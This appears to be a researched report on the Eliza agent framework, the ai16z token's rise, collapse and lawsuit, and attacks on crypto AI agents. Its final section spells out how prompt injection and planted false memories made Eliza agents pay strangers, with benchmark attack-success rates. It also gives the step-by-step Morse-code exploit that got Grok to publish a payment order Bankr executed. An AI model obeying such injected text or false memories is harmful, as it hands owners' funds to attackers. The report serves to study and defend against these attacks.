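Gao and colleagues claim that Eliza has human-in-the-loop support, in a table comparing it with three better-known agent frameworks. The table also credits LangGraph and AutoGPT with this support, but not CAMEL. The paper never explains what counts as support. Version 0.1.8 gives the claim some basis, since it let operators have a person approve posts on X. But the release notes list nothing similar for payments, where approval would matter more.

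The paper also emphasises that every aspect of Eliza is an ordinary TypeScript program "under the full control of its user". A programmer does have that control, since the code is public and adding an approval step between the model's answer and the post would be a small change. But the paper promotes Eliza as usable "without the need for extensive coding expertise". An operator without that expertise can change only what the settings cover, and the later reference pages list no setting that requires approval before posting.

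Controlling the program doesn't mean controlling the text, either. Lampwick's operator could know every line of the code and still be surprised by the post about the ship that was never lost. The Eliza paper describes a long-term aim of building a "fully realized" agent that would plan and carry out tasks "without human intervention", which is a move away from human review.

### What the paper tested

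The paper compares Eliza with rival crypto frameworks using ratings from 0 to 10, which the authors call subjective, from more than 50 AI researchers and senior blockchain developers. Eliza scored higher than RIG, G.A.M.E, ZerePy, Heurist and REI on measures such as the number of blockchains and social platforms supported. The authors don't explain how they chose the respondents or whether each had used all six frameworks. Seven of the fourteen authors worked at Eliza Labs, and one worked at Heurist, which makes one of the rival frameworks.

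The ratings may still be accurate about the breadth of support, which anyone can check by counting plugins. They are poor evidence of how reliably agents behave, because nobody ran the frameworks on the same tasks. Gao and colleagues considered such a test too time-consuming and complicated. Instead, they listed abilities that a crypto agent should have, from creating a wallet to planning independently, and called the list a "Turing Test". By their own account, Eliza was moving from the basic stage to the intermediate one.

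The paper reports results from one standard test, GAIA, which poses practical questions that require reasoning, web browsing and other tools. It gives average scores of 19.4% for three Eliza agents voting on each answer, 29% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 49.3% for a system called Langfun. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because Eliza's is the plain mean of its scores at three levels of difficulty and GPT-4o's is not (its plain mean would be 27.1%), but the ranking is the same either way. GAIA measures whether an agent finds correct answers. It doesn't involve posts, followers or wallets, so an agent could do well on it and still publish something false or buy a worthless token.

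As evidence of adoption, the Eliza paper cites projects with a combined market capitalisation of over $20 billion that had built agents on Eliza by 1 January 2025. That figure is weak evidence of how many agents were running or how well they worked.

The most relevant omission concerns safety. Gao and colleagues say thorough red teaming, in which developers attack their own system to find its faults, is essential for agents that handle money, but they report no red-teaming results. Their list of limitations covers workflows, computing costs and programming languages, but not mistaken posts, bad trades or manipulation by strangers.

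### How the software has changed since

The developers soon reorganised how the framework connects agents to platforms. According to a copy of the early instructions on GitHub, users connected an agent to X by adding "twitter" to the list of clients in its character file. Clients became plugins from version 0.25.8, in February 2025 (elizaOS, 2025). In version 2, "services" connect an agent to each platform, according to MetaLamp. An old character file may therefore need changes before it works with newer software, although the cycle of context, model, action and memory is much the same.

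In June 2025 the project was advertising five upgrades for version 2 (elizaOS, 2025). One was "dynamic character evolution", a name that suggests an agent's personality could change while it runs. If so, the file the operator wrote at the start would be a less reliable guide to later posts. Another was support for trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. These can protect a wallet's key from theft, but depending on the setup, they could also prevent the operator from intervening.

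According to the same summary, X's changes to its programming interface had broken the plugin for many users, and basic access by then cost $200 a month. The current connector page gives two different names for the package an operator needs, and includes a warning that one of them is missing from the project's plugin registry.

The recent elizaOS README presents Eliza mainly as a personal assistant for the web, desktop and phone, with a calendar, an inbox and reminders. Agents can run on the project's own small language models, which are based on Google's Gemma 4 and work offline once downloaded. Scheduled workflows fill a gap that Gao and colleagues listed among Eliza's limitations. The README also describes "approval boundaries" for wallet operations, which the 2025 paper's trading example lacked. It doesn't specify which payments need approval or whether an operator can turn the requirement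 off.

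## How did ai16z and other agent tokens rise and fall?

The Eliza framework became known largely through ai16z, a crypto fund that its founders presented as led by an AI version of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The fund's token rose from nothing in October 2024 to a market capitalisation of about $2.7 billion in early January 2025, then lost 92% of its value by March. People carried out the fund's transactions when it started, and nobody has shown that the AI ever chose its investments. Founder Shaw Walters declared the token dead in August 2026 but is still developing the software.

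### The launch

Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, launched ai16z on 24 October 2024 on daos.fun, a website that had opened four weeks earlier. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) explains that someone who set up a fund there sold tokens to raise money, then traded with the money for a fixed period. Investors could later exchange their tokens for a share of the fund's assets, or sell them if the market price was higher. ai16z raised $75,000 and was due to close after a year.

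The name was a joke on a16z, Andreessen's firm. ElizaOS's launch announcement, *Introducing ai16z* (2024), was signed "Marc AIndreessen, Founding AI" and promised that the fund would have "a high degree of autonomy" even in its early stages.

Within days, the real Andreessen posted "GAUNTLET THROWN" above a picture of the bot's profile and joked that he owned the T-shirt in the fund's avatar. The token's market capitalisation reached a peak of $96.6 million, then fell by almost half by the afternoon of 27 October. The fund owned only about $1 million in assets at the time, so its tokens were valued at roughly 97 times its assets at the peak. Most of that $1 million was in degenai, the token of DegenSpartan AI, another of Walters's agents.

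One early buyer, who posts as Elijah, spent 80 SOL on ai16z and found that he owned about 17% of the supply. *ai16z Recap* (2024), a collection of posts and notes from the first week, includes his account. He had earlier lost almost everything he put into degenai and suspected a fraud, partly because DegenSpartan's posts seemed too human for a program. He changed his mind after talking with Walters for an hour. He gave 11% of the ai16z supply to a fund for developers and kept 5%. At the October high, the 16% he held before the gift was nominally worth over $15 million.

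### How "AI Marc" was meant to weigh advice

People who held enough of the token would be able to talk to the agent in a chat channel and recommend investments. According to ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), notes on a live discussion the day after the launch, the agent would calculate how much money it would have made by following each person's advice and raise or lower its trust in them accordingly. The developers called this a marketplace of trust.

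Later documentation, which survives in a copy titled *Marc AIndreeson*, describes part of the method. Advisers submit a token's address and their confidence in it. Each adviser gets a score between 0 and 1 based on simulated trades at market prices, and the calculation also accounts for risk and reward. A public leaderboard shows the scores without revealing anyone's wallet.

A person's influence would depend on their ai16z holdings as well. The launch announcement described this as a safeguard against malicious manipulation, presumably because someone with a large stake would lose money if the fund did badly. But SolanaFloor's *From memecoins to meme hedge funds* pointed out that traders could buy ai16z just to persuade the agent to spend the treasury on other tokens they owned.

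This is a serious weakness because of how automated pools set prices. If a pool holds *x* dollars' worth of SOL and a buyer adds *d* dollars' worth more, the quoted price rises by a factor of (1 + *d*/*x*)². A fund that spent $100,000 on a token whose pool held $100,000 of SOL would quadruple the price, and whoever recommended the token could sell into the rise. The tip could also look like a success because the fund's own purchase had raised the price. Simulated trades avoid this problem because they don't move the market, but a live fund's trades do. The developers' documentation lists gaming and collusion among the possible perverse incentives, and proposes moderation, audits and anomaly detection as remedies.

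Some supporters thought an AI manager would be more trustworthy than a human promoter. One argued in the first-week recap that an AI "doesn't need to rug you to buy a lambo", meaning that it has no reason to run off with investors' money. But the fund's most obvious conflict of interest involved its founder, Walters, whose other token was degenai. ai16z was the largest holder of degenai, according to *DegenSpartan AI*, another copy of the documentation. An 8% share of ai16z's profits was meant to buy more, which would support the token's price whatever AI Marc thought of it. DegenSpartan's account nevertheless posted that ai16z would never reach a market capitalisation of $100 million, a level it passed within weeks.

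### Who was trading?

AI Marc wasn't trading at first. On 25 October the developers were still adding code to let it swap tokens. According to ai16z's notes, the agent should be able to act on the blockchain on its own, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf". Autonomous trades would come "in the near future". Two days later the team outlined three phases: testing, virtual trading and live trading. During the virtual phase the agent would hold no tokens.

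Posting was further along. According to the same notes, it already needed no human input except occasional repairs. Someone who saw AI Marc or DegenSpartan on X was probably seeing a program post by itself, and could easily have assumed the program also controlled the money.

On 30 October, Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that people ran every fund on daos.fun, including ai16z. It quoted X users celebrating the first AI agent to run a fund by itself, and argued that calling a fund AI-managed was misleading when a human held its private keys. Protos published no wallet records, but the project's own notes support its main point. However, the article wrongly reported that the fund's assets had fallen from about $96 million to $37 million. Those figures were market capitalisations, and the assets were worth around $1 million.

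Some trading does seem to have become automatic later. The documentation on AI Marc describes two fixed rules for selling the fund's tokens:

- If a token's daily trading volume was under $500,000, the program sold at most $500 of it at a time, at least five hours apart.
- If the volume was higher, the program sold whenever somebody else bought, in an amount equal to 20–40% of that purchase.

Selling a $100,000 position under the first rule would have taken about six weeks. Selling this slowly avoids crashing the price, but an ordinary trading script could have followed both rules without a language model or a trust score.

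Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, looked for autonomous trading in ten prominent projects, chosen from more than a thousand that offered AI trading or investment services. They found that only three, including ai16z, actively traded pooled money. They couldn't tell whether an agent or a person had started any of ai16z's transactions, because a blockchain records what a wallet did but not who was using it. The Eliza team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. By then the team was describing its aim as a marketplace where people supply private information and agents turn it into advice, which is much more modest than a fund that invests by itself.

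### How the token and the framework promoted each other

After its first week, ai16z had about 6,800 token holders, and roughly 400 people had bookmarked Eliza's code on GitHub. By 13 December, according to Know Your Meme, the code had over 4,200 bookmarks and 148 contributors, and the token's market capitalisation was about $891 million.

The token gave programmers a reason to work on Eliza. Elijah's donated tokens were meant to pay developers gradually as they reached agreed milestones. In the 25 October discussion, the developers talked about how AI programmers could raise money by issuing tokens instead of going to venture capitalists. In November, the project and the company Ryze Labs announced a $5 million programme for people building agents. Every popular agent built with Eliza then gave traders another reason to buy ai16z.

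Eliza was open source, so anyone could use the software without owning ai16z tokens. Token holders had a more concrete claim on the fund's treasury, but it was worth far less than the tokens. Yu and colleagues put the treasury's highest value at $23 million and the token's highest market capitalisation at $2.72 billion, about 118 times as much. They found that the equivalent ratio was below 1 for established services such as the lending platform Aave. The treasury's main holdings were degenai, another small token called fxn, and ai16z itself.

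In early December 2024, an X user called SHL0MS announced that the Eliza framework would manage the content of @god and @s8n, two joke accounts that post as God and Satan. Know Your Meme credits this announcement with making Eliza go viral. The accounts were a fairly safe choice, since nobody was relying on them for accurate information.

### Virtuals, aixbt, Luna and Zerebro

Eliza's main rival was Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating agents and selling tokens tied to them. Virtuals began issuing these tokens in October 2024 through a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy more. Once a token reached a set valuation, it moved to an ordinary trading pool. Buyers needed the platform's own currency, VIRTUAL, to buy any agent's token, so demand for one agent's token also increased demand for VIRTUAL.

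People had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025. Creating one took little technical skill. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that most were basic connections to outside services and that "not a ton" were capable of advanced trading.

The best-known agent on Virtuals was aixbt, which used social media and blockchain data to post market commentary and trading suggestions on X. It gave advice but didn't manage its followers' money. Its token had 421,080 holders at the end of November 2025, when the agent had $3,393 under management. Luna, also on Virtuals, was an animated singer that performed in livestreams and sent small token payments to people on X. Zerebro, on Solana, released a rap album that Blockworks' *Crypto AI agents are mostly old tech in new packaging* called "actually kind of good".

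The same reporter was unimpressed by nearly everything else. He found a memecoin about how great AI is, which one AI had told another to create, with a market capitalisation of over $19 million. He thought ai16z was worth watching because it planned to have AI partners invest autonomously. This suggests that a reasonably careful reader at the time could see that they weren't doing so yet.

By the end of 2024, X users were running into AI agents whether or not they cared about crypto. An article from the news site CoinDesk, republished by CryptoNewz (2024), reported that for weeks, AI bots had been the first to reply to nearly all of CoinDesk's posts, offering summaries, reactions and occasional sarcasm. Pairs of bots were also "launching" tokens together, although a person still had to issue the token after the bots came up with the idea.

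### The peak and the crash

The ai16z token peaked at about $2.47 in early January 2025. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, a summary of the later lawsuit against the project, dates the peak to 2 January, while Yu and colleagues date it to 9 January. Yu and colleagues put the token's peak market value at $2.72 billion, which matches a price of $2.47 and a supply of 1.1 billion tokens. The complaint puts it at more than $2.6 billion. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) places the peak in December, which is probably a mistake.

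| Date | Market capitalisation of ai16z | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 27 October 2024 | $96.6 million at its high, then about $50 million | The Block |
| 30 October 2024 | $37 million | Protos |
| Mid-December 2024 | $891 million | Know Your Meme |
| Early January 2025 | $2.6–2.7 billion | ClaimDepot; Yu and colleagues |
| March 2025 | About $0.2 billion (92% below the peak) | Calculated from ClaimDepot |
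| Late September 2025 | $104 million | The Block |

Other agent tokens fell at the same time. Six of the ten that Yu and colleagues tracked on Eliza and Virtuals reached their highest market capitalisation between 2 and 14 January 2025. The agents had different purposes and developers, so the shared peak suggests that traders were responding to the idea of AI agents more than to any particular agent. The agent tokens in the study fell by an average of 93% from their highs. SOL, the currency most of them traded against, fell 54% from its high to its low over the study period, so the wider fall in crypto prices explains only part of the crash.

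In September 2025 Walters told The Block that projects using Eliza had surpassed $20 billion in combined value. That figure was the Eliza paper's total for 1 January, before the crash.

### Who made money

Yu and colleagues estimated that about 62% of the 925,323 wallets that had held tokens from eleven Solana agent projects had lost money by early 2026, though usually not much. The estimate counts both completed sales and tokens still held at that time. Among the 28% of wallets that had made money, the top 1% made 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion.

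Two-thirds of the 323,320 wallets that held ai16z lost money, and the median result was a loss of $3.93. One wallet made $158 million and another lost $75 million. Holders as a group lost about $4.5 million, or only $14 per wallet on average, and the token mainly moved money from late buyers to early ones.

Yu and colleagues calculated a combined loss of $191.7 million across all eleven projects in the study. About $166 million of that, or 87%, came from one small project, Aiccelerate DAO, whose 9,982 wallets lost $16,614 on average. Part of that loss may be an artefact of the method. The researchers inferred trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so they couldn't distinguish a purchase from a gift. If a founder or adviser received free tokens when the price was high, the calculation would treat the tokens as bought at that price and record a huge loss when the price fell.

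The same problem affects the study's finding that the projects' treasuries made $34.3 million while their token holders lost money. Yu and colleagues call the treasuries' profits "paper gains", but ai16z's treasury, by far the largest at its height, held $138,957 at the end of November 2025. Much of the profit must therefore have come from tokens that had already left the treasuries, and the method counts those as sold even if the project only transferred them elsewhere. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the holders' combined profit at the peak, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. Two of its three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. They interpret the losses as signs of an immature market and propose standards for better agents, though their data would also support a harsher conclusion.

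### How large did the sector become?

Estimates of agent tokens' total value depend on what counts as an agent token. Yu and colleagues, who looked at investment agents, put their combined value at over $3 billion, more than 80% of it in ai16z at the peak. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, used a much broader definition that includes blockchain networks such as NEAR. In a 2026 update, they counted 979 tokens worth $16.03 billion on 1 September 2026, with the ten largest making up 57.8% of the total.

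A group of 275 tokens tracked from April 2025 to September 2026 lost 36.4% of its combined value. This loss was smaller than ai16z's partly because tracking began after the crash, and so missed the worst losses, and partly because the large networks held up the total. Among the few trading agents tracked individually, the median token kept only 9% of its April 2025 value. New tokens kept appearing, and by September 2026 about 39% of all tokens in the wider survey were worth less than $100,000.

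Virtuals did better than its rivals. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) compared 13 agent projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals accounted for about 90% of their combined market capitalisation, at $409 million. Most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million. The platform had an advantage over the agents it hosted, because it could benefit from new launches even if earlier ones had failed.

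### A new name and a new token

The project changed its name to ElizaOS in January 2025 at a16z's request. Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto division, said on a podcast on 28 January that people were confusing the project with the firm. The token kept its old name until the autumn.

In September the team announced that holders could exchange each ai16z token for six new ones, called ELIZAOS. The exchange reduced holders' share of the supply because, as Bankless' *Eliza's Ethereum Migration* explains, the project's treasury received four new tokens for every six that went to a holder. Someone with 11 million old tokens owned 1% of the original 1.1 billion. After the exchange they had 66 million out of 11 billion, or 0.6%.

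ElizaOS (2025) describes this on its token page as an increase in supply from 6.6 billion to 11 billion, "+40%". The increase is 67%, and 40% is the new tokens' share of the total. Only 882 million of the extra tokens entered circulation at once, to supply exchanges and trading pools, so holders' share of the tokens in circulation initially fell by about 12%. The rest were delayed by up to three years. According to the project's newsletter, some holders in its chat questioned the larger supply. They had some reason to be surprised, because the project had assured holders in the first week of ai16z that Walters couldn't create more tokens by himself, an assurance that became irrelevant when the project issued a new token.

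Conversion to the new token opened on 6 November 2025, but on 11 November the project limited it to ai16z balances recorded in a snapshot at 11:40 UTC that day. The team said it wanted to stop arbitrage, in which traders buy the old token cheaply, convert it and sell the new one, pushing down its price. But anyone who bought ai16z after the snapshot couldn't convert it in the normal way. Kraken's *Notice of AI16Z migration* (2025) told the exchange's customers that their new tokens would depend on the snapshot and not on what they currently held, so a customer who had sold everything on 12 November would still get new tokens, while the buyer would get none.

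South Korean exchanges objected. In a notice published by Bloomingbit, Coinone complained that the project hadn't disclosed the snapshot time promptly and had no clear position on tokens bought afterwards. Another exchange, Bithumb, suspended deposits, according to *AI16Z hit with DAXA trading alert, Bithumb and Coinone issue investment warning* (Thuo, 2025). Thuo gives ai16z's market capitalisation on 24 December as $1.91 million, but this covers only the old token, which was nearly worthless by then because it no longer gave buyers a right to the new one.

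### The lawsuit

On 20 April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain, filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York. He sued Walters, Walters's company Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson and the DAO itself, on behalf of everyone who had bought the token since its launch. By ClaimDepot's summary, the complaint made these main allegations:

- The project borrowed the names of Andreessen and his firm without permission in order to gain credibility.
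- It advertised an autonomous AI fund manager when people were in control. The complaint cited the Protos report as evidence.
- In November 2024 Walters said publicly that there would be no new coin while he was preparing one. When he released it on 19 November, an older token with almost the same name lost 87% of its value.
- A wallet linked to one of the project's partners sold tokens just before that release.
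- The migration of 2025 diluted holders by 40% without prior disclosure and gave the difference to insiders.

The complaint made six claims, under New York and California consumer law and for negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment, but no securities claims. It identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses, far fewer than the roughly 215,000 that Yu and colleagues' figures imply.

Some allegations were better supported than others. The project's own notes confirm that people were executing the fund's transactions in October 2024. But the project had disclosed this to anyone who read those notes or its FAQ, which would have helped the defence. The increase in token supply is also documented, although the complaint's description of a tenfold expansion is misleading, because most of the increase came from exchanging each old token for six new ones. The project's token page explained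 the larger supply, but the page's change log starts on 6 November, the day the exchange began, so it doesn't show that holders knew in advance. The claim about the partner's sales rested on blockchain data that no court examined.

According to a project log, a core developer known as Odilitime replied that the suit had no merit and that the team had the code to prove it had built everything it promised. Working code may rebut the charge that the project was a facade, but it doesn't show who was running the fund. Walters later called the claim "ridiculous" and said the project had settled because it couldn't afford to fight.

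The case ended in July 2026 without a ruling on the merits. The dismissal was with prejudice for Pikabea's claims, which means he can't bring them again. For the rest of the proposed class, it was without prejudice, so other holders remained free to sue.

### The end of the token

Walters announced on X in early August that the foundation behind the token was winding down. "The token is dead. Completely," he wrote, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The settlement had used up the remaining treasury, leaving little for anyone else who sued to recover. Holders could expect no buybacks or other support. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's market capitalisation at about $305,000 and reported that Walters said he owned none of the tokens.

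Walters blamed a token community he described as obsessed with gambling and complaints. He said that he owned the intellectual property, would keep developing Eliza as open-source software, and would never again allow a token to be tied to it. Development could continue because the framework had never needed the token to run. Other projects have ended up in a similar position. Among 364 projects with both a token and public code, Shen and colleagues found 107 whose developers were still updating the software although the token had fallen below $1 million.

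## How have outsiders taken control of such agents?

Some attackers broke into operators' accounts and control panels, much as thieves took Andy Ayrey's X account through his phone number. Others only had to write a message, because the software wrongly treated their text as an instruction.

An agent that answers the public is vulnerable to such messages because its harness gives the model the operator's instructions and strangers' replies as one text. Developers train models to follow instructions, and nothing in the text reliably shows a model which instructions come from someone entitled to give them. If the agent can post or make payments, a stranger who gets it to follow a single instruction can publish under its name or spend its money.

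### Prompt injection and memory injection

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In lecture slides from UT Austin, an injection is direct if the attacker controls the prompt, and indirect if the attacker controls something the agent reads later, such as a web page or an email. A reply on X is hard to classify because it is addressed to the agent, but the harness fetches it as data.

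Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe what the model receives at step *t* as a context with four parts:

*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

Here *p* is the user's request, *d* is outside data, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the stored history. The model turns this context into probabilities for different actions. An attacker tries to change one part of it to make an action of their choice likely, such as a transfer to their own wallet. Prompt injection changes *p* or *d*, while memory injection changes *h*.

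A false memory outlasts the conversation because the agent stores it. A stranger's text that arrives as incoming data (*d*) on Monday is part of the history (*h*) on Tuesday, where it looks like the agent's own record. It stays in the database when the program restarts, and it can return to the prompt until somebody finds and deletes it. Eliza also kept one history for all users and platforms, so a lie told on Discord could affect what the agent did on X.

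### The attacks on Eliza

Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation connected an Eliza agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They then replied to one of its posts with a plain request for 0.001 ether. The agent sent it, first in test currency and then in real money (about $2).

Eliza's developers successfully kept the wallet's private key hidden from the model. But the model could still choose the transfer action, and the plugin would then sign the payment. The prompt encouraged this by instructing the model to include an action whenever a post requested something similar to a listed action.

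The researchers next put tags around everything that came from X and told the model to treat the tagged text as data. This blocked the simple request, but the defense failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. That payment was in the agent's history, so a new request for money looked like normal business.

For the memory attack, they sent the agent a Discord message containing invented conversation history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When another user later asked it on X to make a transfer, the agent sent the money (test currency this time) to the attackers' address. That user had done nothing wrong and could not see the false memory.

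An attacker who can write to the agent's database can change its memory directly, without the Discord message. The researchers showed this with a second agent, again on a test network, by inserting an entry that redirected future transfers. The attack requires a break-in or a badly configured server, but many Eliza agents kept their memories with online storage services. Patlan and colleagues also cite a demonstration on the Virtuals platform in which attackers altered agents' character files to make them promote fraudulent tokens.

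### What the benchmark measured

To measure how often such attacks work, the team built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. An attack counts as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested four models with three sets of instructions. The default set did not explicitly warn about tampering, the second warned against harmful instructions in memories and data, and the third told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. All three sets marked retrieved text as data. The table pools the paper's results for the three types of task.

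| Model | Prompt injection: default | With warning | Told to confirm | False memory: default | With warning | Told to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 58% | 18% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 5% | 95% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | 13% | 78% | 64% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 1% | 75% | 51% | 40% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four, resisted nearly every prompt injection but followed false memories in 55% of all its tests. Patlan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on their own history. That seems right, but the tests start after the attacker has planted a memory and the harness has retrieved it. The chance that a stranger on Discord could rob a given agent would be lower than these percentages.

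The benchmark told the model to ask the user for confirmation but didn't force it to, and the attacks that succeeded were cases where the model went ahead. The results therefore don't support the claim by d’Oleire Uquillas, in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an article for Princeton's AI lab, that forcing user confirmation "didn't help much". The instruction also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks under the default instructions and only 25 when told to confirm, presumably because there was nobody in the simulation to say yes. So part of the apparent protection came from agents that did nothing. The study didn't test an approval step written into the harness, which the model can't skip.

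Further training worked much better. The team fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 3,000 ordinary requests and 2,199 blockchain requests to which they had added false memories. On simpler, single-step tasks, the number of successful memory attacks fell from 103 out of 121 (85.1%) to two (1.7%). The model completed 87.1% of tasks when nobody attacked it, slightly more than before. However, the team tested the model on the same kind of attack they had trained it on, so the results don't show how well it would resist an attacker who knew about the training and tried something else. They also didn't report results for the fine-tuned model on the longer tasks.

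AI systems unrelated to Eliza or crypto have the same weakness. In *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, the security writer Schneier describes a researcher who planted false memories in ChatGPT in 2024 and used them to copy a user's conversations to his own server. Patlan and colleagues also attacked Browser-Use, an open-source agent that operates websites, and tried to make it leak a user's name, address and date of birth. Without defences, more than 80% of the attacks succeeded. Warnings and tags stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single false memory still sometimes worked.

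### How Eliza's developers replied

Shaw Walters answered that operators can require validation and authentication before an agent pays anyone, according to Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025). He accepted that the research raised questions about agents with more control over the computers they run on. Atharv Singh Patlan, the paper's lead co-author, replied that authentication wouldn't help, because the false memory changes where the money goes, so the attacker receives it even when the real administrator orders the transfer.

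Patlan has the stronger argument on authentication, but Walters is still right that an operator can add controls outside the model. Patlan and colleagues themselves suggest one such control, a fixed list of approved addresses. The code would refuse a payment to any other address, whatever the model's memory contained. They also suggest confirmation by email or phone, but consider this a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. They would rather train models to handle money as cautiously as a financial officer would. d’Oleire Uquillas prefers fixed rules for now, with good reason, because an operator can add one today without knowing what the next attack will look like.

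Eliza's developers have since added some protection. elizaOS's *Trust (runtime)* describes an optional feature that gives known users trust levels and requires a minimum level for sensitive actions. Like authentication, it checks who is asking. The project's *Security architecture* page lists ten kinds of protection, including a separate password for exporting private keys, but has no section on prompt injection or false memories. The password doesn't stop an attacker from getting the agent to make a payment, because that doesn't require exporting the key.

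### The aixbt theft

At 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025, someone got into the control panel of aixbt, the market commentator on Virtuals, and queued two replies. The agent then sent the intruder 55.5 ether from one of its wallets, worth about $106,200 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*.

Reports disagreed about whether anyone had fooled the AI. The agent's account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. The agent's maintainer, who posts as 0rxbt, said the theft was "not a result of agent manipulation". The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes him, but its summary attributes the theft to "malicious prompting".

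The maintainer's version is more convincing. A language model has no special knowledge of how a break-in happened, and will write a plausible story in its usual style if asked. This one also gave the loss as 30 ether in another post. The accounts are partly compatible, though, because the intruder's text probably did prompt the transfer. But it arrived through a channel that the agent was supposed to obey, so even a model that always ignored strangers would have sent the money. The team temporarily closed the panel and moved its keys.

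### Grok and Bankr

Bankr is a bot that launches tokens and moves crypto for people who write to it on X. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users publicly on X. Neither company seems to have planned for the bots to transact with each other.

On 7 March 2025, an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token to launch through Bankr. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB. Bankless' *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025) reports that the user then launched the token, but the creator's share of trading fees went to a wallet in Grok's name, so Bankr evidently treated Grok as the creator. Sixteen more tokens followed. DRB's market capitalisation passed $30 million, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025).

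The first theft came almost immediately. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, wrote on 7 March that somebody had tricked Grok into sending away its fees. BlockTempo, a Taiwanese crypto news site, reported that the wallet had earned more than $182,600 in fees in total, though it isn't clear how much of this the thief got. Within a week, Bankr had stopped responding to Grok.

That block later disappeared when Bankr's developers rewrote their software. On 4 May 2026, Bankr sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to a stranger. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. The attack reportedly went as follows:

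1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked larger powers to transfer funds.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded it and published the result, which was an order to Bankr in plain English.
4. Bankr read the order on X, took it as coming from the wallet's owner and made the payment.

The transfer is visible on the blockchain. The Morse code is less certain, because the attacker deleted the post before CryptoSlate could read it.

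Grok had only decoded a message, which people often ask chatbots to do, although headlines said someone had tricked it. The costly mistake was Bankr's rule that anything Grok published could be a payment order. Nobody was managing the wallet, either. Bankr had created it automatically, as it does for every X account that interacts with the bot, and 0xDeployer said the wallet had no administrator at xAI. Bankr's documentation described a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients, but these controls were optional and of little use without someone to turn them on.

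0xDeployer announced that 80% of the funds had come back. A group of DRB holders called the incident theft and said the attacker had offered to return the money only after they obtained his personal details. Bankr restored a stronger block on Grok and now lets account owners switch off payments triggered by replies on X.

At the end of May 2026, it emerged that hackers had used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, some with large followings. The assistant doesn't post, but hackers could get it to change the email addresses attached to accounts by asking. Hutchinson (2026), in *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents*, reports that this apparently still worked after Meta had tried to fix it.

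### What prior review would have caught

The table sorts the incidents by what failed and considers whether prior review would have stopped them.

| Incident | What failed | Would prior review have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ayrey's X account, October 2024 | Phone carrier and account login | No, because the thieves posted as Ayrey |
| Grok's fees, March 2025 | Bankr's rule for accepting orders | Yes, if someone had approved payments |
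| aixbt, March 2025 | Access to the operator's control panel | Only if approval took place outside the panel |
| Grok's DRB, May 2026 | Bankr's rule, after a rewrite removed the block | Yes, if someone had approved payments |
| Instagram accounts, May 2026 | Meta's checks on who owned an account | Only if the reviewer had checked ownership |

None of these is clearly a failure of the model alone. The closest is the researchers' 0.001 ether example, in which the model chose to pay a stranger who had simply asked, but the framework also contributed by letting the payment go through.

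Reviewing posts before they go out would do little against a false memory. A reviewer would have seen a friendly answer about flowers and approved it, because the harmful text went into the database and never appeared in a post. Reviewing payments has a better chance of catching the attack, since the attacker's address has to appear in the transaction. But an Ethereum address is 42 characters long, and a reviewer who expects a payment of that size may not check every character. Automatically checking the address against an approved list is more reliable.

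Later monitoring would have detected all of these thefts, but only after the money was gone. The DRB holders recovered most of their money because they identified the thief.

### Defences in 2026

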